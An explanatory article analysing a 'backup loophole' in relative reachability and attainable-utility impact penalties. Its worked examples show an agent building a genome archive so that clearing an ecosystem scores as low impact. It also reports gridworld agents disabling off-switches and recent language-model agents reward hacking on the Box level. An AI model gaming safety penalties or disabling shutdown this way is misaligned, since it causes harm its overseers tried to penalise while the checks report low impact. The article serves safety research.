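# The backup loophole in reachability and attainable-utility impact penalties

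## What do reachability and attainable-utility penalties measure?

An impact penalty is a term that designers subtract from an AI agent's reward in proportion to how much the agent changes the world or its own options. Designers use one because nobody can list in advance everything an agent should leave alone. For example, an agent told to reduce wild animal suffering, or to free land for another use, could do well at either task by clearing an ecosystem, since a bare valley has plenty of free land and no suffering animals. The task description includes no instruction to preserve the ecosystem, so the penalty should deter the agent by subtracting more reward than it would gain from the clearance.

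Relative reachability (RR) and attainable utility preservation (AUP) are two well-known penalties based on an agent's options. RR penalizes the agent for states of the world it can no longer reach, and AUP penalizes it for changes in how well it could pursue a set of other goals. Suppose the agent first sequences the genomes of the valley's species, freezes some cells and records which species lived where. If the penalty treats these samples and records as a means of restoring the ecosystem, the ecosystem counts as recoverable and the penalty shrinks, whether or not anyone could really rebuild it. This reduction is the backup loophole, and whether it exists and how large it is depend on what exactly the two penalties measure.

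### Task reward minus deviation

Both penalties come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from a numerical score. A state is a complete description of the world at one moment, and an action is something the agent can do in it. The next state depends on the current state, the action and sometimes chance. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the reward is the number the agent receives after each action. The agent looks for the policy with the highest total reward. A discount factor between 0 and 1 shrinks rewards that arrive later. At 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 per cent of its original value. The no-op is an action with the same effect as switching the agent off for one step, which gives "doing nothing" a definite meaning, at least in a toy world.

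Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the agent's total reward for a step as

r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁; bₜ₊₁)

where sₜ is the state at time t, aₜ is the action and r is the task reward. The letter b stands for the baseline, a state that serves as the point of comparison. The function d measures how far the actual state deviates from the baseline, and β sets how heavily that deviation weighs against the task. The pattern is still the standard one: *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes the side-effects literature as a set of methods that define a baseline, often one of inaction, and penalise deviations from it.

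Scaling the penalty by β lets the agent do some irreversible things and not others. If a vase stands in its way as it crosses a room, walking round the vase takes only slightly longer, so a modest penalty is enough to save the vase. If it has to make an omelette, it must break eggs, and a large reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty. A hard rule against irreversible change would forbid the omelette however large the reward. But β can be hard to set. Naiff and Goel (2023) explain in *Low-impact agency* that the agent does nothing if β is too high and does harm if it is too low, and that there may be no workable range in between.

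Clearing the ecosystem is more like making the omelette than breaking the vase, because the agent earns its reward by clearing the land. It will leave the land alone only if the penalty, β · d, exceeds the total reward it would gain. A small penalty won't deter it, and anything that lowers d can make clearing worthwhile.

### The baseline

The simplest baseline is the starting state, the world as it was when the agent started running. But the world also changes by itself. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate this with a sushi restaurant in which a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry diner. Once the diner has eaten, states containing the dish are no longer reachable, and the baseline penalises the agent for that loss even though the agent didn't cause it. The agent can avoid the penalty by taking the dish off the belt. Similarly, an agent managing a valley would have a reason to stop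 a pond from silting up.

The inaction baseline replaces the starting state with the state the world would be in now if the agent had never acted. The diner eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But this baseline creates a different bad incentive, known as offsetting. Suppose the belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns a reward for lifting it off. The vase breaks in the comparison world, so after the rescue the agent is penalized at every step for the difference between its intact vase and the broken one. It can end the penalties by collecting its reward and then putting the vase back on the belt.

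*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise inaction baseline to remove this incentive. It compares the current state with the one that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing instead of its last action. Once the vase is off the belt, doing nothing leaves it intact, so there is nothing to offset. Each action incurs its penalty only once. Capturing delayed effects also requires an inaction rollout, which projects both states forward as if the agent did nothing from then on. The stepwise baseline is still used, for example in the side-effect penalty of *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025).

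Krakovna no longer favors the stepwise inaction baseline. On the podcast AXRP, she gave the example of an agent that has to leave the house to go shopping. Once it opens the door, "doing nothing" means leaving the door open, which could let in wind or burglars. Closing the door then counts as a deviation, so the agent is penalized for it. She would rather keep something like the ordinary inaction baseline and deal with the vase on the belt by writing a better task reward, though she said she had no good general answer.

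### Reachability and relative reachability

Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of a state y from a state x as

R(x; y) = max over π of E[γᵣ^N]

Here π is a policy, N is the number of steps π takes to get from x to y, and E is the average over any randomness. The reachability discount factor γᵣ lies between 0 and 1. If the agent can always get from x to y in ten steps but never in fewer, and γᵣ is 0.99, then R(x; y) is about 0.90. If it can never get there, N is infinite and R is 0. Every state has reachability 1 from itself.

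Setting γᵣ to 1 gives undiscounted reachability, in which time drops out:

R(x; y) = max over π of P(N < ∞)

Undiscounted reachability is the probability that the agent ever reaches a given state under the best policy. A state the agent could restore in a thousand years scores the same as one it could restore tomorrow.

The most direct way to turn reachability into a penalty is to charge the agent for the difficulty of getting back to the baseline:

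UR(s; b) = 1 − R(s; b)

Krakovna and colleagues call this measure unreachability. Its defect is that one irreversible change already brings it to its maximum of 1. An agent that has broken one vase can break ninety-nine more at no extra charge. RR repairs this by looking at every state and not just at the baseline:

RR(s; b) = (1/|S|) · Σₓ max(R(b; x) − R(s; x), 0)

S is the set of all states, and |S| is the number of states. The penalty is the average, over every state x in S, of how much less reachable x is from the actual state than from the baseline. A state that has become more reachable counts as zero, so gaining access to one state cannot offset losing access to another.

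An example from the appendix of the same paper shows the arithmetic. A room contains two vases, the agent's goal is to do nothing, and it has one action for breaking each vase. Both vases are intact in state s₁, one or the other is broken in s₂ and s₃, and both are broken in s₄. No action repairs a vase. The undiscounted reachabilities are as follows.

| From | to s₁ | to s₂ | to s₃ | to s₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
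| s₁ (both intact) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| s₂ (first vase broken) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| s₃ (second vase broken) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| s₄ (both broken) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose the baseline is s₁ and the agent has broken the first vase, which puts it in s₂. It has lost access to s₁ and s₃, two of the four states, so the penalty is 1/2. Now suppose the baseline is s₃, because the second vase would have broken anyway if the agent had done nothing. From s₃ the agent could have reached s₃ and s₄, and from s₂ it can reach s₂ and s₄. It has lost access only to s₃, and gaining access to s₂ does not reduce the penalty, so the penalty is 1/4. If the baseline is s₁ and the agent breaks both vases, it loses access to three states and the penalty is 3/4. Unreachability is 1 in all three cases.

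Discounting lowers the penalty slightly, from 1/2 to (1 + γᵣ)/4, because s₃ was already one step away from s₁ and so counts for γᵣ rather than 1.

These numbers depend on the zeros in the table, which are there because the agent has no way to repair a vase. If it had a repair action that always worked, every entry would be 1, and the undiscounted penalty for breaking a vase would be zero even if the agent never repaired one. When Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, raised the possibility of fixing the vase, Krakovna pointed to the discounted version, in which the time needed for the repair still adds a penalty.

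In a toy world the designer knows which entries in the table are 1, but elsewhere the agent has to fill them in using its own world model, which predicts what its actions would do. Naiff and Goel stress that no agent has access to the true dynamics of the universe, so it will compute both the baseline and the deviation with an imperfect model. They add that an agent could have an incentive to lower its measured impact by changing its model while leaving the world as damaged as before. They found hardly any literature on either problem as it bears on impact penalties. In the ecosystem example, where x is a state in which the forest stands, R(s; x) is therefore the probability of success that the agent's model predicts under the best plan the agent can find, even if nobody has ever carried out such a plan.

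### Attainable utility

AUP puts goals where RR has states. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary rewards r₁, r₂ and so on, which the agent is not supposed to pursue. For each of them, Qᵢ(s, a) is the total discounted reward that the agent could collect by taking action a in state s and from then on pursuing goal i as well as possible. With ∅ for the no-op, Turner and colleagues define

PENALTY(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

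SCALE(s) = Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

and give the agent the reward

r(s, a) − λ · PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s)

The weight λ has the same role as β. The penalty is divided by SCALE because the units of the auxiliary rewards are arbitrary. Without this division, doubling all the auxiliary rewards would double the penalty even though the world would be no different.

In the room with two vases, suppose there are two auxiliary rewards, one per vase, and each gives 1 point for every step that begins with its vase intact. If the agent does nothing, the discounted total for each reward is 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. If it smashes the first vase, the first total falls to 1, for the current step, and the second is unchanged. PENALTY is then γ/(1 − γ), SCALE is 2/(1 − γ), and their ratio is γ/2. At 0.996, the discount factor Turner and colleagues used by default, the ratio is 0.498. This figure depends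 on the choice of auxiliary rewards. If the only one were for the second vase, the penalty for smashing the first would be zero.

Turner and colleagues argue that AUP mostly does not need a careful choice of auxiliary rewards, because the values of different goals tend to rise and fall together. Spilled paint in a factory, for example, is bad for every goal that involves a clean floor. An agent that preserves its ability to pursue many arbitrary goals will then often preserve its ability to pursue the right one, even if nobody included it among the auxiliary rewards.

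The vertical bars in PENALTY mean that AUP, unlike RR, penalizes any change in ability, including an improvement. Turner and colleagues had shutdown in mind. Suppose an agent predicts that it will be shut down if it does nothing. Avoiding shutdown increases its ability to pursue nearly every goal, so a penalty on losses alone would let it do so without penalty.

The two penalties are otherwise similar. Krakovna and colleagues treat both as a weighted sum of differences in value between the baseline and the actual state. Under certain conditions, RR is the special case that has one auxiliary reward per state, given for reaching that state, and ignores gains. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) describes the futures that AUP and a later variant of RR protect as the agent's own options. Neither formula has a separate term for the animals in the valley, which affect the penalty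 only through the states that the agent could bring about or the goals that it could achieve.

### The gridworld tests

Krakovna and colleagues tested the designs on gridworlds, small boards on which an agent moves one square at a time. These included the sushi belt, the vase belt, and Box, which came from an existing suite of safety tests. In Box, a box blocks the way to the goal. The shortest path pushes it down into a corner, where it stays permanently, and a slightly longer path pushes it to the right, where the agent can still move it. Even the push to the right is strictly irreversible, because the agent ends up on the other side of the box and cannot recreate the exact starting position.

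Each agent trained for 10,000 episodes, and the results are averages over 20 runs.

| Board | Unsafe behaviour | Designs that failed | Designs that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | Taking the dish off the belt | RR and attainable utility with the starting-state baseline | All designs with either inaction baseline; unreachability with any baseline |
| Vase | Rescuing the vase, then putting it back | With the inaction baseline: discounted unreachability, discounted RR, and any measure that also charges for gains | All designs with the starting-state or stepwise baseline; undiscounted unreachability and loss-only RR with the inaction baseline |
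| Box | Pushing the box into the corner | Unreachability with every baseline | RR and attainable utility with every baseline |

Unreachability passed Sushi with the starting-state baseline only by accident. The agent can't return to the starting state whatever it does, so the penalty is always 1 and doesn't influence its choices. A loss-only version of attainable utility with the inaction baseline sometimes avoided offsetting, which Krakovna and colleagues attribute to the learning not having converged. Across the three boards, RR and attainable utility with the stepwise baseline did best, along with undiscounted, loss-only RR with the plain inaction baseline.

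These passes are weaker evidence than they look, because the experimenters chose β using a performance measure that the agent never saw. For each penalty and board, they tried eight values between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one that scored best on that measure. The tests therefore show that some β separates good behaviour from bad on these boards, but a designer without access to the hidden measure would have to find it some other way.

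Turner and colleagues tested agents on five boards, including their own versions of Box and Vase, with 30 randomly generated auxiliary rewards and λ at 0.67. Full AUP passed all five, and on their version of Box, five random auxiliary rewards were enough. They ran RR with the inaction baseline and a penalty for losses only, and it failed two boards. The RR agent put the vase back on the belt in one and disabled an off-switch in the other. Krakovna and colleagues also found that agents with the inaction baseline disabled the off-switch when penalized only for losses, but not when penalized for any difference. Turner and colleagues expected RR to pass every board if it used AUP's baseline and absolute values, which suggests that those two choices explain most of AUP's advantage.

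None of these boards contains anything the agent could copy or store. The agents also could not have overestimated what was recoverable. Turner and colleagues' planning agents, which included full AUP and RR, looked nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the board. Krakovna and colleagues' agents initially assumed that no state was reachable from any other, and revised that assumption only after making the relevant moves. On a deterministic board, this rule can err only by underestimating what is recoverable.

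### Use beyond the gridworlds

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) took the first large step up in scale, applying AUP to SafeLife, a game derived from Conway's Game of Life in which small disturbances can spread chaotically. Learning the values of many random goals there would have taken far too much data, so the agent preserved its ability to pursue a single auxiliary reward.

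RR has not been scaled as far. Its exact form needs the reachability between every pair of states, which Krakovna and colleagues acknowledged from the start is not tractable beyond gridworlds. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (Osogami, 2025) still describes both penalties as limited to relatively simple environments, mainly because they require an agent to observe the state of the world. The reversibility penalty in *Learning to Undo* (2025) stores its estimates in a table with one entry for each pair of state and action. No such table exists for a rainforest, and no agent in any of these papers manages land, so the ecosystem case rests on the penalties' definitions rather than on experiments.

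Some papers have tried to loosen the requirements. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) extends AUP to agents that have only beliefs about the state, as one of five components in a scheme for keeping agents correctable. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) keeps the form of the AUP penalty for language-model agents but replaces the Q-values with scores from other models, so the penalty no longer measures attainable utility.

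*Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) observes that researchers have mostly studied risky actions by language-model agents at evaluation time, and the old boards are being used as tests again. Gallego (2026), in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, gave the Box level to Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. The shortcut into the corner earns 45 points of visible reward but only 35 on the hidden measure, while the detour earns 43 on both. The median hidden score was 35 when models could reflect only on the visible reward, and 43 when they also received a one-bit warning for each dangerous step. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, ran four other models on the same level without telling them the goal, and their average hidden scores were 6 to 10 points below the visible ones. Neither study used an impact penalty,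 so the results show that the behaviour RR and AUP were built to prevent persists in recent models, but not whether either penalty would prevent it there.

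## How can an archive make a destroyed ecosystem count as recoverable?

The loophole is easiest to derive for undiscounted RR in a simplified valley with four states, defined by whether the ecosystem still exists and whether the agent has an archive. An archive here is a store of genomes, cells, seeds or ecosystem records that contains no living ecosystem.

| State | Ecosystem | Archive | What the agent can do |
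|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intact | No | Make an archive (to 2) or clear the valley (to 4) |
| 2 | Intact | Yes | Discard the archive (to 1) or clear the valley (to 3) |
| 3 | Cleared | Yes | Discard the archive (to 4), and perhaps reinstate the ecosystem |
| 4 | Cleared | No | Nothing |

In every state, the agent can also take the no-op and stay there. It can make an archive only while the ecosystem exists, because afterwards there is nothing left to sample, so it can't leave state 4. Reinstatement means bringing back a living, self-sustaining ecosystem. The size of the penalty depends mostly on whether the agent can reinstate the ecosystem from state 3.

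### The penalty in each state

The undiscounted reachabilities are as follows.

| From | to 1 | to 2 | to 3 | to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (intact, no archive) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 (intact, archive) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 (cleared, archive), reinstatement impossible | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 (cleared, archive), reinstatement certain | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 (cleared, no archive) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Nothing in this valley changes unless the agent acts, so the baseline is state 1, which is both the starting state and the state that inaction would have produced. An agent that clears the valley without an archive ends up in state 4 and loses access to the other three states, for a penalty of 3/4. If it makes an archive first, it ends up in state 3, where the penalty is 1/2 if reinstatement is impossible, since the agent has lost states 1 and 2, and 0 if reinstatement is certain to work. Making the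 archive incurs no penalty, because every state the agent can reach from state 1 is also reachable from state 2.

This argument is derived from the definitions of Krakovna and colleagues, who do not discuss archives. Nobody appears to have published it or tested it on a trained agent.

The differences are large enough to change what the agent does. Suppose it gains 1 point for every step on which the land is clear, and loses β times the penalty on every step. While the ecosystem stands, it gains and loses nothing. Without an archive, clearing is worthwhile unless β is above 4/3. With an archive that could never bring anything back, that threshold rises to 2. So at a β of 1.5, the agent clears the valley if it can make this useless archive, and leaves the valley alone if it can't. If reinstatement counts as certain, no β is high enough to prevent clearing, because the penalty is zero.

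Even a useless archive lowers the RR penalty, because "cleared, with an archive" is one of the four states in the average and an agent in state 4 can't reach it. Keeping the samples lowers the penalty just as keeping any other object the agent might have lost would.

The size of this credit depends on how the designer divides the world into states. Suppose the description distinguishes nine conditions of the living ecosystem instead of one, and the agent can move between them. There are now twenty states, and the penalty for clearing is 19/20 without an archive and 18/20 with a useless one, so the useless archive makes little difference. Now suppose the description has one intact condition but lists ten stored samples separately, each of which the agent may keep or discard. That makes 2,048 states, and the penalty for clearing is 2047/2048 with no samples and 1/2 with all ten, even if they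 are useless. The credit for a useless archive is therefore partly an artefact of how the states are described, and a designer could shrink it with a better description. In all of these versions, the penalty still falls to zero when reinstatement counts as certain.

### One attempt, or as many as it takes

Reinstatement will usually be neither impossible nor certain. Suppose the archive is enough for a single attempt, which succeeds with probability p and uses up the archive either way. Success takes the agent to state 1, where it can make a new archive and so reach state 2. Failure leaves it in state 4. The reachability of both intact states from state 3 is then p, and the penalty is

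RR(3; 1) = ¼ · [(1 − p) + (1 − p) + 0 + 0] = (1 − p)/2

The penalty is 0.25 when p is 0.5, and 0.05 when p is 0.9. With the rewards above, β would have to exceed 20 to protect the valley from an agent whose archive works 90% of the time. The penalty is a weak deterrent, but it does at least rise as the archive becomes less reliable.

If the agent can try again after a failure, this relation disappears. A genome sequence is a file, and a failed attempt doesn't destroy the file. The agent is still in state 3 after a failure, with the same chance as before. Krakovna and colleagues give a recursive formula for reachability, and without discounting it becomes

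R(3; 1) = p · 1 + (1 − p) · R(3; 1)

If the probability p that an attempt works is above zero, even one in a million, the only solution is R(3; 1) = 1, so the penalty is zero. If p is exactly zero, reachability is 0 and the penalty jumps to 1/2.

Limiting the number of attempts makes the jump less abrupt but doesn't remove the problem. With n attempts, each with probability p of success, the penalty is (1 − p)ⁿ/2. If p is 1 per cent, 69 attempts reduce the penalty to 0.25 and 459 reduce it to 0.005.

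The calculation treats the attempts as independent. This assumption comes with the framework, so the designer need not have chosen it deliberately. Krakovna and colleagues model the environment as a Markov decision process, in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action. If a failed attempt returns the agent to state 3, the next attempt therefore has the same p, no matter how many have failed.

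Real failures tend to share causes. The archive might lack a gut microbe that the animals need, no living relative might remain that could carry an embryo, or the soil might have washed away since the clearance. Repeated attempts would then all fail for the same reason.

Suppose we change the model so that there is a 10 per cent chance that the method can work at all, and if it can, each attempt succeeds 10 per cent of the time. The first attempt then has a 1 per cent chance of success. An agent that treats this as an independent 1 per cent for every attempt calculates a penalty of zero. But unlimited attempts would succeed with a probability of only 10 per cent, so the penalty should be 0.45. After twenty failures, the chance that the method works at all has dropped from 10 per cent to about 1.3 per cent, but the agent with the independent model is as confident of eventual success as it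 was at the start. To calculate the right penalty, the agent has to represent the hidden obstacle, which the four-state description cannot do.

### A real path back

So far p has meant a chance of restoring the ecosystem. An agent might compute a low penalty because such a chance really exists, because its world model wrongly predicts one, or because its description of the world is too coarse to distinguish the archive from the ecosystem. Naiff and Goel divide the design of a low-impact agent into choosing a default world for comparison, a measure of impact and a prediction model. In their terms, a wrong prediction is a fault in the model and a coarse description is a fault in the measure. If the ecosystem really can be restored, neither is at fault, and the definition of undiscounted RR requires a penalty of zero.

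What counts as a real path depends on what the agent can do. A more capable agent can undo more, so it receives a lower penalty for the same clearance. *Towards a New Impact Measure* considers the extreme case in its "Omni Test", where an agent suddenly gains perfect control over every particle in the universe. A good measure should still assign a high impact to any plan by which such an agent would greatly change the future. Undiscounted RR would fail this test because the agent could restore any arrangement of particles and so would never lose access to a state. The penalty weakens in the same way, though to a lesser degree, for an agent that can rebuild ecosystems.

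### A mistaken prediction

Suppose that reinstatement is impossible but the agent's world model predicts otherwise. Reachability is a maximum over policies, so the ecosystem counts as recoverable if the model rates even one plan highly, and the search for the best plan tends to select plans that the model overrates. If the agent considers 100 plans, none of which would work, and its model has an independent 1 per cent chance of wrongly approving each, the chance that it approves at least one is about 63 per cent. With 500 plans, the chance is over 99 per cent. A bigger archive could make this worse by giving the agent more plans to consider.

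An agent usually discovers such errors by acting on them. If a plan earns less reward than the model predicted, the agent can lower its estimate. But an agent that clears the valley and leaves the archive in storage never tests its restoration plan, so nothing corrects the prediction. The gridworld agents of Krakovna and colleagues avoided this problem by counting only moves they had already made. An agent managing a real valley could follow the same rule only by clearing some land and trying to restore it.

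### A coarse description

Exact states are of little use outside toy worlds. Leaves fall and animals move about, so the forest will never again be in precisely the state it was in this morning, whatever the agent does. Krakovna and colleagues foresaw this difficulty for large state spaces, and an appendix to their paper defines a similarity-based reachability that gives the agent credit for getting close:

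R_δ(x; y) = max over π of lim (t → ∞) E[exp(−δ(xₜ, y))]

Here xₜ is the state the agent reaches after following policy π for t steps from x, and δ is a distance between states. The exponential turns distance into similarity, which is 1 at distance 0, about 0.90 at 0.1, and about 0.05 at 3. This formula is undiscounted; the discounted version averages similarity over time and gives earlier steps more weight. Krakovna and colleagues prove that the formula reduces to ordinary reachability if δ is 0 between identical states and infinite between all others.

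The result depends on how the designer defines δ. Suppose two states count as close when they contain the same set of genomes, whether in living animals or in a freezer. States 1, 2 and 3 contain the same genomes, so the distance between any two of them is 0 and R_δ(3; 1) is 1. The agent therefore counts as reaching the intact ecosystem from the cleared valley without doing anything. Its penalty is zero even if reinstatement is impossible, and this time the world model is correct.

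A description that is only partly blind to the difference has a milder version of the same fault. Let d be the distance from state 3 to either of the intact states, and suppose that the agent can do no better than keep its archive. The penalty is then

RR_δ(3; 1) = (1 − exp(−d))/2

This is the formula for a single attempt with similarity in place of the probability of success. If the archive scores as 90 per cent similar to the forest, the agent's penalty is 0.05, the same as for a 90 per cent chance of getting a living forest back.

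Any workable distance between states has to ignore some details, though no designer would knowingly choose one that ignores whether the animals are alive. In a thought experiment in *Reversible changes* (Armstrong, 2019), a robot can take the shortest way through a shallow pool if it kicks a bucket of water into the pool. If people care only about the quantity of water, the robot can undo this by refilling the bucket from the pool. If they need the exact balance of salts for an industrial process, undoing it takes a lot of difficult work. If the bucket holds the last bath water of someone's late husband and they care about the very molecules, nothing can undo it. Describing states in the finest detail would make almost every action irreversible, and an agent that avoided everything irreversible would then do nothing.

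Armstrong concludes that any useful measure of irreversibility has to include some information about human preferences. Donald Hobson, a commenter on the essay, proposed a physical criterion instead, under which two buckets that look the same would count as different if they led to large differences later, such as whether a reactor explodes. Armstrong answered that people's idea of "similar enough" varies with their purposes and doesn't match any such criterion. Hobson's proposal would help somewhat with the valley, since a cleared valley and a forested one soon differ in water, soil and temperature. But it wouldn't settle whether a plantation with the same runoff is close enough to the old forest.

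Other authors have reached similar conclusions. *Towards a New Impact Measure* argues that scaling up RR would require a sensible representation of the world and a perfect distance metric, and that neither is likely to have a simple definition. Naiff and Goel recall an older argument against measuring impact by large physical objects. Under such a measure, if an AI's actions slightly shifted the planets' orbits over a billion years, they would displace so much mass that killing all humans would look trivial. On AXRP (2021), Krakovna agreed that a measure with no information about human values probably can't be useful, and suggested putting that information into the representation or into weights on the states.

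The designer can easily fix this particular case by counting only living, breeding populations, which puts state 3 far from state 1. But someone has to know that living populations matter, and impact penalties were meant to spare designers from having to list what matters.

### Could and would

A better model and a better description do not fix the case where the agent really can restore the ecosystem. R(3; 1) is then high because some policy leads from state 3 to state 1, but the agent may never follow that policy. In the example, the agent earns 1 point per step in state 3 and incurs no penalty. Restoring the ecosystem would lose it that point without reducing the penalty, so it never does so, at any β. It does have a reason to keep the archive, because discarding it would lead to state 4 and a penalty of 3/4. Its best policy is to make the archive, clear the valley and store the archive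 for ever.

An agent whose task is to reduce wild animal suffering has an even stronger reason not to use the archive, because restoring the ecosystem would bring back the suffering the agent was rewarded for ending. Reachability does not depend on whether the agent would want to restore it. Krakovna and colleagues point out that even the discounted version counts only the time needed to reach a state, not the reward the agent would lose on the way. A state one step away counts as almost fully reachable even if that step carries a large negative reward. They suggest adding a term for this loss.

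One published test already depends on the difference between what the agent could do and what it does. Krakovna and colleagues explain that undiscounted, loss-only RR passed the vase-belt test because taking the vase off the belt is reversible, so the agent receives no penalty and has nothing to offset. The agent could have put the vase back, but the desired outcome was for it not to. In the valley, the same rule gives no penalty for destroying an ecosystem that the agent could restore but doesn't.

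In his comment on Armstrong's essay, Hobson defined an action as reversible if some later action would approximately reverse it, even if the robot never takes that later action. He added that perhaps a human could press a reverse button. This matters because it leaves the decision to someone who may want the ecosystem back.

*Abortable plans* (Yudkowsky, 2016) describes a stricter arrangement. An AI that has to paint a car pink builds tiny self-copying machines to do it, and designs them all to self-destruct if its operators give an "abort" instruction. The AI plans from the start for the half-finished job and the abort to have little impact together. An archive has no such trigger, and RR does not require the agent to rebuild the valley when people ask, or to have the equipment ready if they do.

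Crediting the agent for what it could do has a reasonable defence. On AXRP, Krakovna said that side effects matter because people may later want the agent to do something else in the same environment. Someone who asks for flowers on the table next week will need an unbroken vase. Her later method, which is equivalent to RR in deterministic environments, rewards the agent for its ability to carry out hypothetical future tasks of this kind, which nobody actually assigns. On this view, an agent with a working archive has done nothing wrong, since it could supply a forest if a future task called for one.

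The defence works well for a box that the agent has pushed aside and could push back. It is weaker for the valley, because it assumes that someone will ask for the forest and that the agent will still be there to provide it. Naiff and Goel call RR and AUP "indexical" measures, meaning that they measure what the agent itself can attain. If only the agent knows how to use the archive, the ecosystem stops being recoverable once someone switches the agent off. *Towards a New Impact Measure* notes that RR might also strengthen an agent's incentive to avoid shutdown, because an agent that has been shut down can't reach any state.

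### The nearest unblocked plan

An agent can arrive at this loophole just by searching for the plan with the highest total reward, without intending to deceive anyone. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, describes the general pattern. A designer adds a penalty to rule out a bad plan X, and the agent settles on X′, the most similar plan that escapes the penalty. In the entry's example, an AI that has to make people happy plans to give them heroin. When its programmers penalize that, it switches to cocaine. When they penalize any forcible drugging by the AI, it plans a separate machine to do the drugging, and later plans to pay humans to do it.

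Here plan X is to clear the valley, and plan X′ is to make an archive and then clear it. Both plans have the same effect on the land and the animals.

Arbital lists three preconditions for the pattern, and all three hold for an agent in a real valley. The agent chooses actions by their consequences. The world is too complicated for the designer to have described every plan close to X, unlike noughts and crosses, where one can check every square. The agent also has no complete specification of what people value. A designer would spot X′ at once in the four-state valley, but in a real valley, a rule against giving credit for frozen cells would still leave seeds, sequence data, soil cores and many other things that a model might count as a means of recovery.

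Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied in the comments that people were unlikely to build systems that maximize one thing and use an ad hoc penalty to rule out some bad solutions, because that approach looked "totally doomed". RR is less ad hoc than a ban on heroin. It covers every state of the world and names no forbidden act, so the designer doesn't have to think of ecosystems. But because RR is so general, any preparation that makes lost states count as reachable lowers the penalty for many kinds of destruction.

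A reader commenting on the post *nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* is more optimistic about patching, and argues that people who patch today's chatbots know their systems well enough to write fairly general patches and to recognise when the model itself needs repair. That may be true where developers see the bad output and can try again. But if an agent clears an ecosystem relying on a useless archive, its developers may see the failure only once, after the ecosystem is gone.

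The closest published parallel to the archive is a tactic that *Towards a New Impact Measure* calls ex ante offsetting and lists as a way of gaming AUP. The agent acts early to reduce the penalty for later actions. In the essay's example, an agent whose plan would provoke a strong human reaction prepares in advance to reduce the reaction's effect on its penalty. Making an archive before clearing the valley fits this description, although the essay mentions neither archives nor ecosystems.

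## Does an attainable-utility penalty have the same weakness?

AUP has the same weakness, but the severity depends on which auxiliary rewards the designer chooses to measure the agent's abilities. If the agent's world model predicts that an archive could bring the ecosystem back, clearing the valley only delays goals that need a living ecosystem and doesn't hinder goals that need only the archive.

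### A valley with two auxiliary rewards

Take the four-state valley again, with the discount factor of 0.996 that Turner and colleagues used. Suppose the first auxiliary reward is 1 point for every step that ends with the ecosystem alive. If the agent does nothing, its discounted total is

1 + 0.996 + 0.996² + … = 1/(1 − 0.996) = 250

If the agent clears the valley and the ecosystem can never return, it loses all 250 points. Suppose instead that it has an archive, and its world model predicts that it could have the ecosystem alive again after 50 steps. It would miss the points for those 50 steps, but the later ones would still be worth 250 × 0.996⁵⁰, or about 205, so clearing the valley would remove only about 45.

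The second auxiliary reward is 1 point for every step that ends with the valley's genome sequences in storage. For an agent that already has the archive, this reward is also worth 250, and clearing the valley does not reduce it. The two rewards total 500, so the scaled penalty for clearing is 250/500 = 0.50 if the agent does not expect reinstatement, and 45/500, or about 0.09, if it does. An agent with no archive would lose both rewards and have a penalty of 1.00.

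The drop from 0.50 to 0.09 can change what the agent does. With the penalty weight λ at Turner and colleagues' default of 0.67, the agent loses 0.34 points of reward for clearing the valley when it expects no reinstatement, and 0.06 when it expects reinstatement. If clearing earns a one-time reward of 0.2, the agent clears the valley only when it expects reinstatement.

As with RR, the agent gets this credit without restoring anything. If its model overrates a restoration plan, that plan lowers the penalty as much as a sound one would.

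AUP is meant to give some credit of this kind. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* proves that the AUP penalty is small for easily reversible actions, which makes sense when an agent moves a box that it can move back. In the valley, though, the clearance counts as easily reversible only because the agent predicts that it will be easy to reverse.

### Which auxiliary rewards are in the set

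The penalty for the same clearance varies widely with the auxiliary rewards.

| Auxiliary rewards | Cleared, no archive | Cleared, archive useless | Cleared, reinstatement predicted after 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living ecosystem only | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.18 |
| Stored sequences only | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| One for the ecosystem, nine for sequences | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

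If the designer includes only rewards for the living ecosystem, a useless archive doesn't lower the penalty, but the predicted reinstatement still cuts it by more than four-fifths. Each reward that an archive can satisfy also lowers the penalty, because it adds to the total that the penalty is divided by without adding to the loss.

Rewards unrelated to the archive can also reduce the penalty. Suppose the designer adds a third reward, for open ground, to the "one of each" set. The agent could clear the valley on the next step, so clearing it now changes the total it can earn from this reward by only 1 point, but the reward adds 249 to the scale. The penalty drops to 0.34 without reinstatement and 0.06 with it.

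Turner and colleagues generated auxiliary rewards at random instead of choosing them by hand, giving each state its own random number between 0 and 1 for each reward. A patient agent pursuing such a reward would go to the highest-numbered state it could reach and stay there. From the intact valley it can reach all four states, and the highest of four such numbers averages 4/5. Once the valley is cleared, an agent with a useless archive can reach two states, and the average is 2/3. With no archive it can reach only one, and the average is 1/2.

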